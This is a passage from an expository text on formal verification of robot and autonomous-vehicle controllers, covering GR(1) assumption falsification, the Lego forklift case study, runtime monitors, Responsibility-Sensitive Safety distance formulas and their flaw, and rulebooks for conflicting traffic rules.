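The 2008 paper also requires that the robot cannot trivially make the assumption false. For example, if the assumption is that some output the robot controls eventually comes on, the robot can leave that output off forever, and every guarantee that depends on the assumption no longer applies.

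The doorway specification has this fault in a less obvious form. Suppose the robot starts in the pharmacy with the sensor reading "clear", moves into the doorway, as its step rule permits, and stays there. From the next step on, the sensor never reads "clear" again, although nobody is in the robot's way. The assumption GF clear is therefore false, which makes the implication true, and the robot satisfies its specification without ever visiting the ward. A synthesis tool may return this controller because it looks for any controller that satisfies the formula, and parking in the doorway is a simple way to satisfy it.

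In this case the engineer could redefine *clear* to mean "nothing other than the robot is in the doorway", but redefining a predicate doesn't always help. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze of six cells, where a passage in the middle is the only route between the upper and lower halves. Each robot must repeatedly visit two corners. The first robot's specification assumes that the second keeps visiting its own corners, since the passage must then become free from time to time. When Majumdar et al. ran slugs on this specification, it produced a controller that lets the first robot avoid its task by making the assumption false. If the second robot does not set off at once, the first parks in the passage forever. If the second does go through, the first drives to one of the corners that the second needs and stays there.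 Rewording "clear" would not fix this, because the assumption concerns only the second robot's visits.

In slugs, as Conner and colleagues explain, the robot must keep its step rules for as long as the surroundings have kept their starting conditions and step rules, even if a recurring assumption fails later. If the specification were a plain implication from assumptions to guarantees, a robot that was going to make a recurring assumption fail by blocking the doorway forever could also break its step rules on the way there.

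### The Lego forklift

In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) tried the method on a real machine. Their forklift had sensors for stations, obstacles and cargo, an emergency button, and motors for its wheels and fork. It had to keep delivering cargo between stations without hitting anything. The first version of the specification had 7 assumptions and 12 guarantees, and synthesis took about two seconds. The resulting controller had 3,412 states, too many to check by hand, so several faults were discovered only when the forklift drove.

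An early assumption was that the forklift's distance sensor would be clear one step after a turn. The controller looked fine on inspection, but on the floor the forklift made a 90-degree turn in a corner, faced another wall, and stopped. Maoz and Ringert considered weakening the assumption to "turning eventually leads to a clear sensor". With that version, the forklift turned once, then stopped and waited for the obstacle to disappear, since the assumption implied that it would. The final version assumes that the sensor will clear if the forklift keeps turning or backing up, but not if it stops or drives forward.

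Maoz and Ringert also encountered the parked robot problem in practice. They had assumed that the station sensor's reading would not change while the forklift stood still, and that driving forward would eventually take the forklift off the station. In some runs the forklift drove forward on a station, was still on it one step later, and stopped for good. Standing still kept the sensor reading from changing, so the second assumption could not come true. The controller had only 80 states at this stage, and the tool could label each controller step with the reason for it, so they found the cause and rewrote the assumption. They report that later controllers were too large for this kind of inspection.

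Other faults came from the sensors. In the first version, the controller waited two seconds after each action, so the forklift was at rest when it took its readings. The second version ran about 20 times a second and got less reliable readings. Once, the sensor wrongly reported a station, and the forklift stopped to drop its cargo. The next reading showed no station, which violated the assumption that the reading doesn't change while the forklift is at rest, and the forklift got stuck in a loop of stopping. Another time, the distance sensor repeatedly detected and lost an obstacle at the edge of its range, so the controller counted more than two obstacles between stations, although the specification assumed at most two. The forklift then kept driving forward and no longer stopped for obstacles.

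This last failure is the most worrying, because an error in counting obstacles meant that the specification no longer required the forklift to avoid them. The assumption about two obstacles looks like a harmless simplification, and the formula doesn't show that the robot's safety depends on it.

Sometimes Maoz and Ringert couldn't write the assumption they needed. They wanted the forklift to leave a station only with cargo on board, but this was unrealizable because a station might never have any. A suitable assumption would have had to describe each station's area and how the forklift could search it, which proved too complicated to express in GR(1). They let the forklift leave empty instead. This single case study with a toy robot shows that such faults can occur even when experts in the method write the specification, but it can't show how common they are.

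### Repairs for falsified assumptions

In 2010 Klein and Pnueli proposed a test to detect specifications that a robot can exploit in this way. They call a specification well-separated if the robot can never force the surroundings to violate the assumptions made about them. The test removes the robot's starting conditions and step rules and replaces its recurring goals with an impossible one, so the robot can win only by making an assumption false. If it can do so from at least one state that can arise, the specification is not well-separated. The doorway specification fails the test because the robot can make an assumption false by parking.

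The test finds an opportunity for exploitation that a particular controller might never use. Two robots that share a narrow passage can always block each other, so an engineer who insisted on a well-separated specification might have to give up a sensible assumption. Conner and colleagues therefore treat a failed test as a warning. They also audit the finished controller for deadlocks and for states from which it can no longer reach its goal, and they don't deploy it if it fails.

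The tests covered tasks ranging from making coffee to flying a quadcopter. One way of writing the specifications assumed fair outcomes, roughly that an action the robot keeps retrying eventually succeeds. Some of these specifications were realizable, but their controllers could enter loops from which the robot could not reach the goal. The audit detects these loops before the robot runs, but someone still has to change the specification.

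Majumdar and colleagues change the synthesis instead. Their algorithm accepts a controller only if, after every finite stretch of behaviour, the surroundings can still satisfy the recurring assumptions made about them. On the maze, it produces a controller that makes the robots take turns in the passage, as a designer would want. The calculation has one more level of nesting than the usual one, but its worst-case running time grows at the same rate.

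This approach has its own drawbacks. Some realizable specifications have no controller of this kind, so the tool may report failure where slugs would have returned a controller. The new condition depends on what could have happened at each point, so no LTL formula can express it and no recording of a single run can show whether a controller meets it. The condition also sets no deadline, so a robot that blocked the doorway for an hour at a time would satisfy it as long as it always moved aside eventually.

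A third repair handles assumptions that fail briefly through no fault of the robot, as when the forklift's sensor flickers. Maoz and Ringert point to a method by Ehlers and Topcu (2014), in which the controller tolerates a fixed number of violations of the step rules that the surroundings are assumed to follow. With this method, the forklift might have kept working correctly despite a false station reading. But each violation the controller must tolerate adds to the behaviour it has to handle, so a specification that is realizable with no violations may be unrealizable with one. The designer also has to choose the number in advance, and a faulty sensor can cause more violations than that within a second.

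### Assumptions about people and whole families of places

People are the hardest part of the surroundings to describe. If the specification lets them do anything, the robot freezes or no controller can meet the specification, but a simple rule about their behaviour is likely to be wrong. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) try to learn the assumption instead. Their example is a driver following another car on a single-lane road, with an assistance system that can give a hint or apply the brakes.

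The method starts with a driver model built in ACT-R, a psychological theory written as a program that simulates how people perceive and decide in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm feeds this simulated driver sequences of gaps to the car in front, sorted into four sizes, and records the driver's responses. It then builds a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions that responds in the same way. A synthesis tool uses this machine as the human player in a game and looks for a strategy that keeps the car from hitting the one in front. The resulting system leaves the driver alone when the gap is comfortable, gives a hint when it shrinks and brakes when it becomes critical.

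The guarantee holds if the driver behaves like the 13-state machine, which is very different from a real driver. The machine always reacts the same way to the same sequence of gaps, whereas people vary. It approximates a simulation, and random testing was the only check on its accuracy. Hajnorouzi and colleagues plan to run the controller against the full simulation and feed any failures back into the learning, but they had not yet done this in their case study and had no data from real drivers. For now, the main benefit is that the assumption about the driver is written down in a form that an experiment could refute.

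A designer can specify a range of possible physical surroundings instead of a single map. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues check a drone's fixed flight policy against a whole family of environments. They limit features such as the number of obstacles and no-fly zones but leave their positions unspecified. A solver then searches for a permitted arrangement and a flight through it that violates the mission's requirements. If it finds one, engineers get a concrete map and route to study. If none exists, the policy meets the requirements in every arrangement within the limits, which no number of test flights on sampled maps could establish.

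The result still depends on assumptions. If the limits allow five obstacles, the result no longer applies when there is a sixth. The drone also moves in discrete steps in the model. But an operator can check "at most five obstacles" before take-off much more easily than "the surroundings resemble our test maps".

### Monitoring assumptions while the robot runs

A robot can also check its assumptions while it is running. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives a monitor for this from the model used in a safety proof. In each control cycle, the monitor compares the latest measurements with the previous ones and tests whether the model allows that change. For the delivery robot, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and an assumed top speed of 2 m/s for people, nobody should move more than 0.2 metres between two readings. If someone has moved 0.4 metres, the proof no longer covers the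 situation, and the robot can switch to a fallback such as braking.

By then it may be too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the monitor detects a person running at the robot at 4 m/s from 2 metres away. The robot is driving towards them at 1 m/s and brakes at once at 2 m/s². It needs half a second to stop, but the runner reaches it after about 0.44 seconds, while the robot is still rolling at about 0.1 m/s. Braking makes the collision gentler, but the robot has still broken the passive safety rule.

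*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, a 2019 paper, tests a monitor of this kind in a driving simulator. The monitor checks both the controller's decisions and the vehicle's resulting motion. The decisions rarely failed the check, but the motion failed more often as the simulated physics departed further from the simple model in the proof. On one course, a human driver and several of the controllers failed often because they strayed from the track. Well-tuned controllers came close to full compliance everywhere. The proof therefore applied for most of the driving time, and the monitor identified when it didn't.

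Monitors can check step rules but not recurring assumptions, which are liveness properties. The designer can replace "clear again and again" with "clear at least once every five minutes", which a monitor can check. The new assumption is stronger and will sometimes be false, but when it is, the robot can call for help.

### What a robot can still promise

What remains after an assumption fails depends largely on how the designer grouped the conditions. Suppose the delivery robot's whole specification is

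(slow ∧ GF clear) → (G safe ∧ GF ward)

where *slow* means that nobody ever moves faster than 2 m/s and *safe* is the passive safety rule. Read as a plain implication, this lets a blocked doorway excuse the robot from passive safety, although the two have nothing to do with each other. The designer can instead write two contracts:

(slow → G safe) ∧ ((slow ∧ GF clear) → GF ward)

Now a blocked doorway disrupts only the hospital's deliveries. A similar separation might have kept the forklift stopping for obstacles even after it miscounted them. However, this makes synthesis harder, because several implications joined in this way do not generally fit the GR(1) form.

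*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) treats a specification as a set of assumptions and a set of guarantees, so that software can remove or weaken individual formulas and compare the resulting versions.

Designers can also write the fallback into the guarantee. Alice's path follower needed information about which gear the van was in, but it couldn't communicate with the transmission directly, and sensors could fail. The follower was therefore required, at every moment, either to have the correct gear information or to command full braking. Since commanding full braking satisfies the requirement, it can still hold when hardware fails. Wongpiromsarn derives it from separate requirements on the follower, the software that controls the gears and brakes, and the network between them. However, the network is only required to deliver every message eventually, with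 no time limit, so the proof does not show how far the van might travel before the brakes respond.

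## How well does a proved rule for safe driving distance hold up?

On a public road, many of a vehicle's assumptions have to be about other drivers. In 2017 Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology company, proposed a set of such assumptions and matching duties called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that a car boxed in on a busy motorway can't stop other cars from hitting it, a difficulty the delivery robot also had. They therefore require only that a self-driving car never cause an accident, and they try to define mathematically when a car is to blame.

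"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" favors a proof over test driving because demonstrating its safety target on the road would take about 30 billion miles. The target is one death per billion hours of driving, a thousand times lower than the rate it estimates for human drivers.

RSS formalises five rules that a driving instructor might give:

1. Don't hit the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
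3. Don't insist on your right of way, because others have to give it to you.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any accident you can, provided you don't cause another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define one safe distance for two cars driving forwards in the same direction and another for cars moving towards each other. In the second case, the car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. They separate the two cases because a rule that blamed whichever car hits another from behind would blame the rear car even if the front one rolled back into it while climbing a hill, when most people would blame the front one.

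### The following distance

The distance to the car ahead is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision even when the lead car suddenly brakes at up to *B*. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *A*. It then brakes at *b* or harder until it stops.

In the worst case, the lead car travels v_f²/2B metres before it stops, where v_f is its speed at the start. The rear car, starting at speed v_r, needs the static safety distance that Mitsch and colleagues proved for a ground robot, which is v_rρ + Aρ²/2 metres while it responds and (v_r + Aρ)²/2b metres while it brakes. Its stopping point must be behind the lead car's, so the minimum distance is

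d = v_rρ + Aρ²/2 + (v_r + Aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. RSS subtracts the lead car's stopping distance, because a moving car doesn't normally stop on the spot.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond. The rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds and 55.1 metres while braking from 21 m/s. The lead car stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore about 40 metres, which the rear car covers in two seconds. This matches the "two-second rule" for human drivers, which Mobileye uses to introduce the formula. If the rear car brakes at only 2 m/s², its braking distance doubles and the minimum distance rises to about 95 metres.

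When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. Within ρ seconds it must start braking at *b* or more, and keep braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. RSS proves by induction over time that the rear car never hits the lead car. A collision can't happen while the distance is safe, and each time the distance becomes unsafe, the formula has left enough room for the proper response.

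A car can apply the rule to every other car separately and obey the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this depends on how they divided duties between cars. If a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with its duty to brake for the car in front.

Like the contracts between robot components, the guarantee is conditional. If a boulder falls in front of the lead car and stops it dead, the car doesn't travel the 25 metres it would normally need to stop. A rear car that was 40 metres behind and brakes at 4 m/s² will hit it at about 14 m/s. By the definition, the rear car is not to blame. It might still be able to stop in time by braking harder, because *b* is only the minimum braking the rule requires. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the logic behind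 RSS, describes *b* as the strongest comfortable braking. If the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency, it stops after about 38 metres, just short of the lead car.

### A collision the formula misses

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) checked the formula as part of a joint project to validate and improve RSS. Intel funded the work and employed Weast, so the check was not independent. They confirmed the formula for common situations but found that it can miss a collision because it compares only where the two cars stop.

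Suppose both cars are again travelling at 20 m/s with a response time of 0.5 seconds, but the rear car doesn't accelerate. The rear car now brakes harder, at 8 m/s² against 4 m/s² for the lead car. The formula gives 10 + 25 − 50 = −15, so the minimum distance is zero. The table shows how far each car travels after the lead car starts to brake.

| Seconds | Lead car (metres) | Rear car (metres) | Rear car's gain (metres) |
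|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 31 | −1 |
| 5 | 50 | 35 | −15 |

The rear car gains on the lead car until both are down to 16 m/s, one second after braking begins. It needs a starting gap of at least 1 metre to avoid a collision, even though it would stop 15 metres sooner.

The error is larger when the rear car is catching up than when both cars drive bumper to bumper at 72 km/h. If the rear car is travelling at 25 m/s and everything else stays the same, the formula gives 1.6 metres, but the car needs 9.1 metres. At 1.6 metres, it would hit the lead car while moving about 6 m/s faster.

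Koopman and colleagues correct the formula by also calculating the gap the rear car needs at the moment both cars have the same speed. If the rear car has better brakes and is still faster than the front car at the end of the response time, the minimum distance is the larger of the two results.

Defenders of RSS can reply that the original proof never covered this case. In the middle of the proof, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that the rear car's minimum braking, b, is weaker than the lead car's maximum braking, B, which is false when b = 8 and B = 4. Koopman and colleagues themselves describe the problem as outside the scope of the original analysis. Hasuo states the assumption openly and calls it "crucial" to the proof.

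The formula ensures that the rear car's stopping point is never beyond the lead car's. If the cars are touching, the rear car's stopping distance, v_r²/2b, is therefore at most the lead car's, v_f²/2B. When *b* is smaller than *B*, the rear car must be the slower of the two, so the cars are moving apart. When *b* is larger, the rear car can be faster at the moment of contact, which is a crash.

The reply is correct about the proof, but the assumption appears in neither the definition of a safe distance nor the lemma that gives the formula, so an engineer who copied the formula from the lemma would have no warning of it. The definition is sound, since it depends on whether the cars collide at any time, and it gives the right answer of 1 metre in the first example. The mistake is treating the formula as equivalent to the definition for all values of *b* and *B*.

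As intended, *B* is a cautious upper limit for all cars and *b* is moderate, so the assumption would normally hold. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also suggest a larger *b* for robotic cars, because they can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. If a designer did this and also reduced *B* for a heavy lorry ahead, the proof could stop applying. Never setting *B* below *b* avoids the problem but requires a longer distance. In the first example, using 8 m/s² for both cars raises the required distance from 1 metre to 10.

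*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticises RSS more generally for expressing its rules as equations of motion without formalising them in logic, which can hide ambiguities. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) formalised the rule for following another car in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, where b < B had to be a precondition. They proved the rule safe for cars driving in the same direction. They then derived specific controllers from it and compiled them to Python so that the proof still applied to the compiled code.

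### What the brakes can really do

Correcting the formula is simple compared with finding the right numbers to put into it. On a flat road, friction limits a car's deceleration to μ times 9.8 m/s², where μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road. That limit is nearly 8 m/s² on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) but only about 1 m/s² on ice (μ = 0.1).

Downhill slopes make this worse, because gravity pulls the car forward and the tyres press less firmly on the road. On a road that falls 1 metre in every 10, a car on ice with μ = 0.1 can't slow down, so the minimum distance is infinite if the slope goes on.

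Cornering also uses friction. A car travelling at 20 m/s round a bend with a radius of 80 metres needs 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration to stay on the road. If its tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, about 6.2 m/s² is left for braking. RSS describes positions along the lane as if the road were straight. This simplifies the proof but leaves the bend out of the formula, so someone has to reduce the braking rate *b* to account for it.

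The two cars' tyres may follow slightly different paths, so measuring the road's average friction isn't enough. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car that brakes on a strip cleared of snow while the car behind, a little to one side, is on ice. The lead car's braking ability is also hard to judge from outside. Most cars can't brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but better tyres or brakes can raise the limit, and the strength of the driver's leg also affects how hard the car brakes. The rear car's brakes may be hot, wet or worn.

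A designer could assume values pessimistic enough to cover all of this. The next table shows the effect for cars travelling at 20 m/s, with the original response time and acceleration and a lead car that brakes at 8 m/s². The last column assumes every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance.

| Rear car's braking | Minimum distance | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
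| 4 m/s² | 40 m | 2.0 s | 1,600 |
| 2 m/s² | 95 m | 4.8 s | 720 |
| 1 m/s² | 206 m | 10.3 s | 340 |

Koopman and colleagues calculate that, at 25 m/s, a car on ice must stay more than half a kilometre behind one on a good surface. Other drivers would hardly put up with a car that kept such a gap on a dry summer day. They would also pull into the gap, and each time the distance would become unsafe and the car would have to brake again.

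Raising *B* also lengthens the required distance, but by less. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that with an infinite *B*, a car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would add 25 metres in the 40-metre example. They call the choice of parameters a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and want regulators to set the values, since these determine what each driver may assume about the others. This is sensible, but it means that the theorem can't settle how safe the road will be, because a regulator who sets *B* at 8 m/s² accepts the collisions that happen when someone brakes harder.

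### Dividing the road into small domains

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing it into many small domains, each with its own limits on factors such as braking, slope and weather. One might cover dry, flat, divided highways at 54 to 56 mph, and another might cover any hill with patches of ice. For each domain, engineers calculate a distance that is safe in that domain's worst case. The car switches between domains as conditions change, so it leaves a very long gap only where there may be ice.

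The proof within each domain uses no probabilities. The only uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right domain, and it can use any available clue to decide. In near-freezing weather, it should switch to a cautious domain before it reaches a bridge, even if it has detected no ice. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow down in case a child it can't yet see follows. A manufacturer could start with a slow, cautious vehicle and add faster domains as engineers validate them.

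Dividing road conditions into domains makes the safety argument easier to inspect, but safety can still depend on whether the car chooses the right domain. Suppose a car selects the dry-road domain and follows at 40 metres, but black ice cuts its braking from 4 to 2 m/s². If the lead car still brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 15 m/s, even though the calculation for a dry road was correct. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of choosing between domains for later work, so their proposal doesn't yet show how often a car would choose wrongly.

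### Avoiding collisions and still arriving

RSS also shares a limitation with passive safety, since a car can obey the rules without getting where it needs to go. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) extends the rules to cover this. Its main example is a car that has to make an emergency stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder, two lanes away, with traffic in the lane between. A car that follows only the original rules may keep braking or waiting to avoid other vehicles until it has passed the stopping place.

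Goal-aware RSS uses statements of the form {P} α {Q} : S, which mean that if the car starts manoeuvre α in a state where P is true, the manoeuvre will end, Q will be true at the end, and S will be true throughout. Here S is that the car keeps its RSS distance from every other vehicle, and Q for the last manoeuvre is that the car has stopped at the right place. Because the end state of one manoeuvre can be the start state of the next, engineers can prove each manoeuvre's statement separately and then combine the proofs.

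Engineers work backwards from the goal. A car travelling at 10 m/s on the shoulder and braking at 2 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If it must first make two lane changes, each taking three seconds, or 30 metres, it must begin the second at least 55 metres before the stopping place and the first at least 85 metres before. If it has to let another car pass first, it must start even earlier. Engineers repeat this for each possible plan, such as merging in front of the neighbouring car or behind it. The finished rule guarantees arrival if the starting condition of at least one plan is true, and gives no guarantee otherwise.

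Hasuo (2023), in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, compares three versions of the software in two runs of this example. In one run, the ordinary controller cut in dangerously. With the original RSS rules added, the car never reached the shoulder. With the goal-aware rules, it braked, merged behind the other car and stopped where it should. In the other run, all three versions reached the shoulder, but the goal-aware one was quicker because it accelerated and merged in front of the other car. These runs suggest that a proved rule need not make a car overly cautious, but two chosen examples can't show how often the goal-aware rules help.

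The main drawback is that every driving scenario needs its own rule and its own proof. One complex scenario takes a few weeks, according to *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), a press release by the National Institute of Informatics about this work, which it did with the carmaker Mazda. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the method to intersections. Hasuo accepts that covering every scenario would take an enormous effort, and suggests using the existing rules in a runtime monitor, which switches from the main controller to a proved response when a rule is about to be broken. In scenarios without a rule, the main controller keeps driving with no proved response to fall back on.

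### From one company's rule to a standard

Engineers from across the industry have since tried to agree on what a car may assume about other road users. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published the result as the standard IEEE 2846 on 22 April 2022. For a set of common scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions that developers must consider. When one car follows another, for example, they must assume some limit on how hard the car ahead may brake. The standard doesn't require RSS or any other particular model.

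Slides on the draft by IEEE (2022) give these limits as symbols without values. They mention a German regulation that allows a car to assume the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², which would increase the minimum distance in the first worked example from 40 to 45 metres. Agreeing on numbers for pedestrians looks harder. A literature review summarised in the slides found an average speed of 1.8 m/s for people crossing outside a crosswalk in one source, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s in others, which is about as fast as a world-record sprinter. If cars had to assume that any pedestrian might move that fast, the freezing robot problem would return.

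The slides also describe IEEE 2846 as the only standard to offer "a framework for acceptable risk", but according to IEEE's working group page, the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

The standard is still active. The working group followed it with IEEE 3321-2024, a guide to finding suitable values for the assumptions, and an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that RSS was also running in Mobileye's test fleet, and a Chinese industry standard from the same year is based on it. Neither use is evidence that cars following RSS crash less often. Testing that would require crash records from comparable cars with and without RSS, and a count of how often other drivers break the assumptions.

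The 2025 amendment, like the original standard, leaves out errors in perception and prediction, such as the wrong paths the Uber car's software predicted in Tempe.

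## What happens when rules conflict or need exceptions?

RSS divides the duties between cars so that braking for the car ahead never conflicts with a duty to the car behind. Most sets of rules don't guarantee this, so a robot may reach a situation where it can't follow them all. In a 1942 story, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov dealt with this by ranking three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. The Second Law requires it to obey orders and the Third to protect itself, each only as far as the higher laws allow.

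### From "harm" to a list of conditions

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to build the First Law into a planner, a program that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

The word "harm" was the first obstacle. Weld and Etzioni considered scoring every state of the world by how good it is, but the agent would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine them all. Proving in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless would also take too much computation. They therefore let the user list the conditions that matter, using two operators:

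- dont-disturb(C): if C is true when the task begins, it must still be true after every action.
- restore(C): if C is true when the task begins, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself rules that out.

For the files, the user could write dont-disturb(on_tape(f) ∨ exists(f)), which protects every file *f* that isn't on a backup tape. A restore condition suits less important matters, such as closing a drawer after use.

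Whenever the planner considers adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb condition. If an effect threatens a condition, the planner has four possible repairs:

- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing.
- Confront: the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, so the planner prevents those. If lifting a tray spills coffee only when the cup is full, the robot empties the cup first.
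- Evade: the planner satisfies the condition in another way, for example by copying the file to tape before deleting it.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another.

The planner handles restore conditions after it finishes the plan, by adding clean-up goals and abandoning any it can't achieve. Dont-disturb conditions therefore outrank the user's orders, which outrank restore conditions. Because the planner ignores restore conditions at first, it may choose an action that leaves a permanent mess when another would have left none.

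Dont-disturb conditions can never conflict with one another, because they protect only what is true at the start and an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. But they don't protect conditions that become true during the task. Suppose a patient is lying on the floor when the task begins. A robot that lifts the patient and then drops them hasn't violated dont-disturb(¬on_floor), because ¬on_floor was false at the start.

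The notation can mislead experts too. Weld and Etzioni write that dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P) makes the agent leave P as it found it. Under their definition, this constraint forbids nothing, because P ∧ ¬P is never true at the start. Keeping P unchanged requires both dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P).

Weld and Etzioni left the problem of harm through inaction largely unsolved. They warn that a robot with a duty to prevent harm might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. They also assume that the agent knows the initial state completely and that nothing else changes the world. Neither assumption holds for a car in traffic, which also can't follow its rules by doing nothing.

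### A lorry in the lane

Suppose a car is driving in a live traffic lane with a solid line on its left, and has three rules:

- G ¬cross: never cross the solid line.
- G ¬stopped: never stop in the live lane.
- G ¬hit: never hit anything.

A lorry is parked 60 metres ahead of the car and blocks the lane. Overtaking breaks the first rule, waiting breaks the second, and driving on breaks the third. If *stopped* means "slower than 0.1 m/s", the car can delay the choice for up to ten minutes by crawling forward at that speed. If the lorry is still there after that, no trace satisfies all three rules.

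A simple consistency check will miss this conflict, because a car on an empty road satisfies all three formulas. Only a realizability check can find it, and only if the model of the surroundings includes parked lorries. Otherwise the conflict first shows up on the road. A planner that must satisfy all three rules then finds no plan, and the car's next move depends on code that the specification doesn't cover.

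One remedy is to write exceptions into the rules. Let *blocked* mean that a stationary vehicle fills the lane ahead, and *clear* that the oncoming lane is empty:

G (cross → (blocked ∧ clear))

G (stopped → (blocked ∧ ¬clear))

The car may now overtake the lorry when the oncoming lane is empty and wait behind it otherwise. But *blocked* is still true if the lorry is waiting in a queue at a red light. If the oncoming lane is empty, the second formula forbids the car to stop, so it has to cross a solid line to overtake the queue. The designer can exclude queues from *blocked*, but the car then has to tell a queue from a parked lorry. The stopping rule also needs exceptions for the car's own red light and for people crossing the road, and each new exception may create a new conflict.

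Another remedy is to rank the rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority, each with a measure of how badly an outcome violates it. A robot may do worse on one rule only to do better on a higher-ranked one.

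| Choice | Collision | Solid line | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | hits the lorry | no violation | no violation |
| Overtake | no violation | 6 seconds across it | no violation |
| Wait | no violation | no violation | until the lorry leaves |

Suppose a stopped lorry blocks a car's lane, and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line. If avoiding collisions is the top priority, driving into the lorry is the worst choice. If the rule against crossing the line ranks above the rule against stopping, the car waits, even if the lorry is there all night. With the reverse order, the car overtakes, even if the lorry would have left in ten seconds. Neither order gives sensible behaviour for both short and long waits, because no amount of a lower-ranked violation can outweigh a higher-ranked one. If the top rule measures collision risk, a tiny difference in risk can override all the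 other rules, and the car may not move at all.

A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. In that case neither overtaking nor waiting counts as better, so the software needs another way to choose.

Minimum-violation planning gives each rule violation a penalty and looks for the plan with the lowest total, so a robot can still act when it can't satisfy every rule. Suppose a car is waiting behind a parked lorry and has to cross the centre line to overtake. Each second across the line adds 10 points and each second of waiting adds 1. Overtaking takes 6 seconds and adds 60 points, so the car overtakes if it expects to wait for more than a minute. A long enough wait can also outweigh the risk of a serious crash. Suppose a collision adds a million points and the lorry is parked on a blind bend, where overtaking carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a head-on crash. The risk adds an expected 1,000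 points, so the car overtakes if it expects to wait longer than about 18 minutes.

If a planner adds up penalties, a long enough wait can justify risking a collision, and raising the collision penalty only lengthens that wait. A designer can combine this method with a strict limit, for example by forbidding any plan above a fixed risk and then adding up the penalties for lesser violations. Someone still has to choose the limit and the penalties, and the car may again have no permitted plan if every plan exceeds the limit.

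### Putting traffic law into logic

Traffic law contains many such rules, which lawmakers wrote for people who can fill the gaps. Germany's traffic act, the StVO, has been a popular test case. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites two attempts to express traffic rules in temporal logic, one for motorways by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) and one for intersections by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022). *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) reviews earlier formalisations and identifies only one that covered junctions. It also describes work on overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia, that handles exceptions and conflicts by giving some rules priority over others.

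A paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a larger project in which a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company helped produce formal versions of 111 StVO rules for motorway driving. The researchers first defined basic terms, such as "vehicle" and "in front of", and then built the rules from them. The rules form 6,105 pairs, too many to check easily for conflicts by hand.

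Vague terms were a particular problem. For example, the act forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason when others are behind them, but doesn't give a number for "hard" or list the compelling reasons. Its rule on following distance applies only "in der Regel" (as a rule), which allows for exceptions without naming any.

The researchers therefore wrote each rule in two versions, one that detects when a car has certainly complied and another that detects when it has certainly broken the rule. For the braking rule, designers might decide that braking at less than 2 m/s² always complies and that braking at more than 6 m/s² on an empty road never does. Braking at 4 m/s² would then count as neither. Two thresholds represent this uncertainty better than one, but the car still has to decide how hard to brake. If it must always be certain to comply, it may drive more cautiously than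 the law requires, but if it only has to avoid certain violations, it may do things that a court would later judge illegal.

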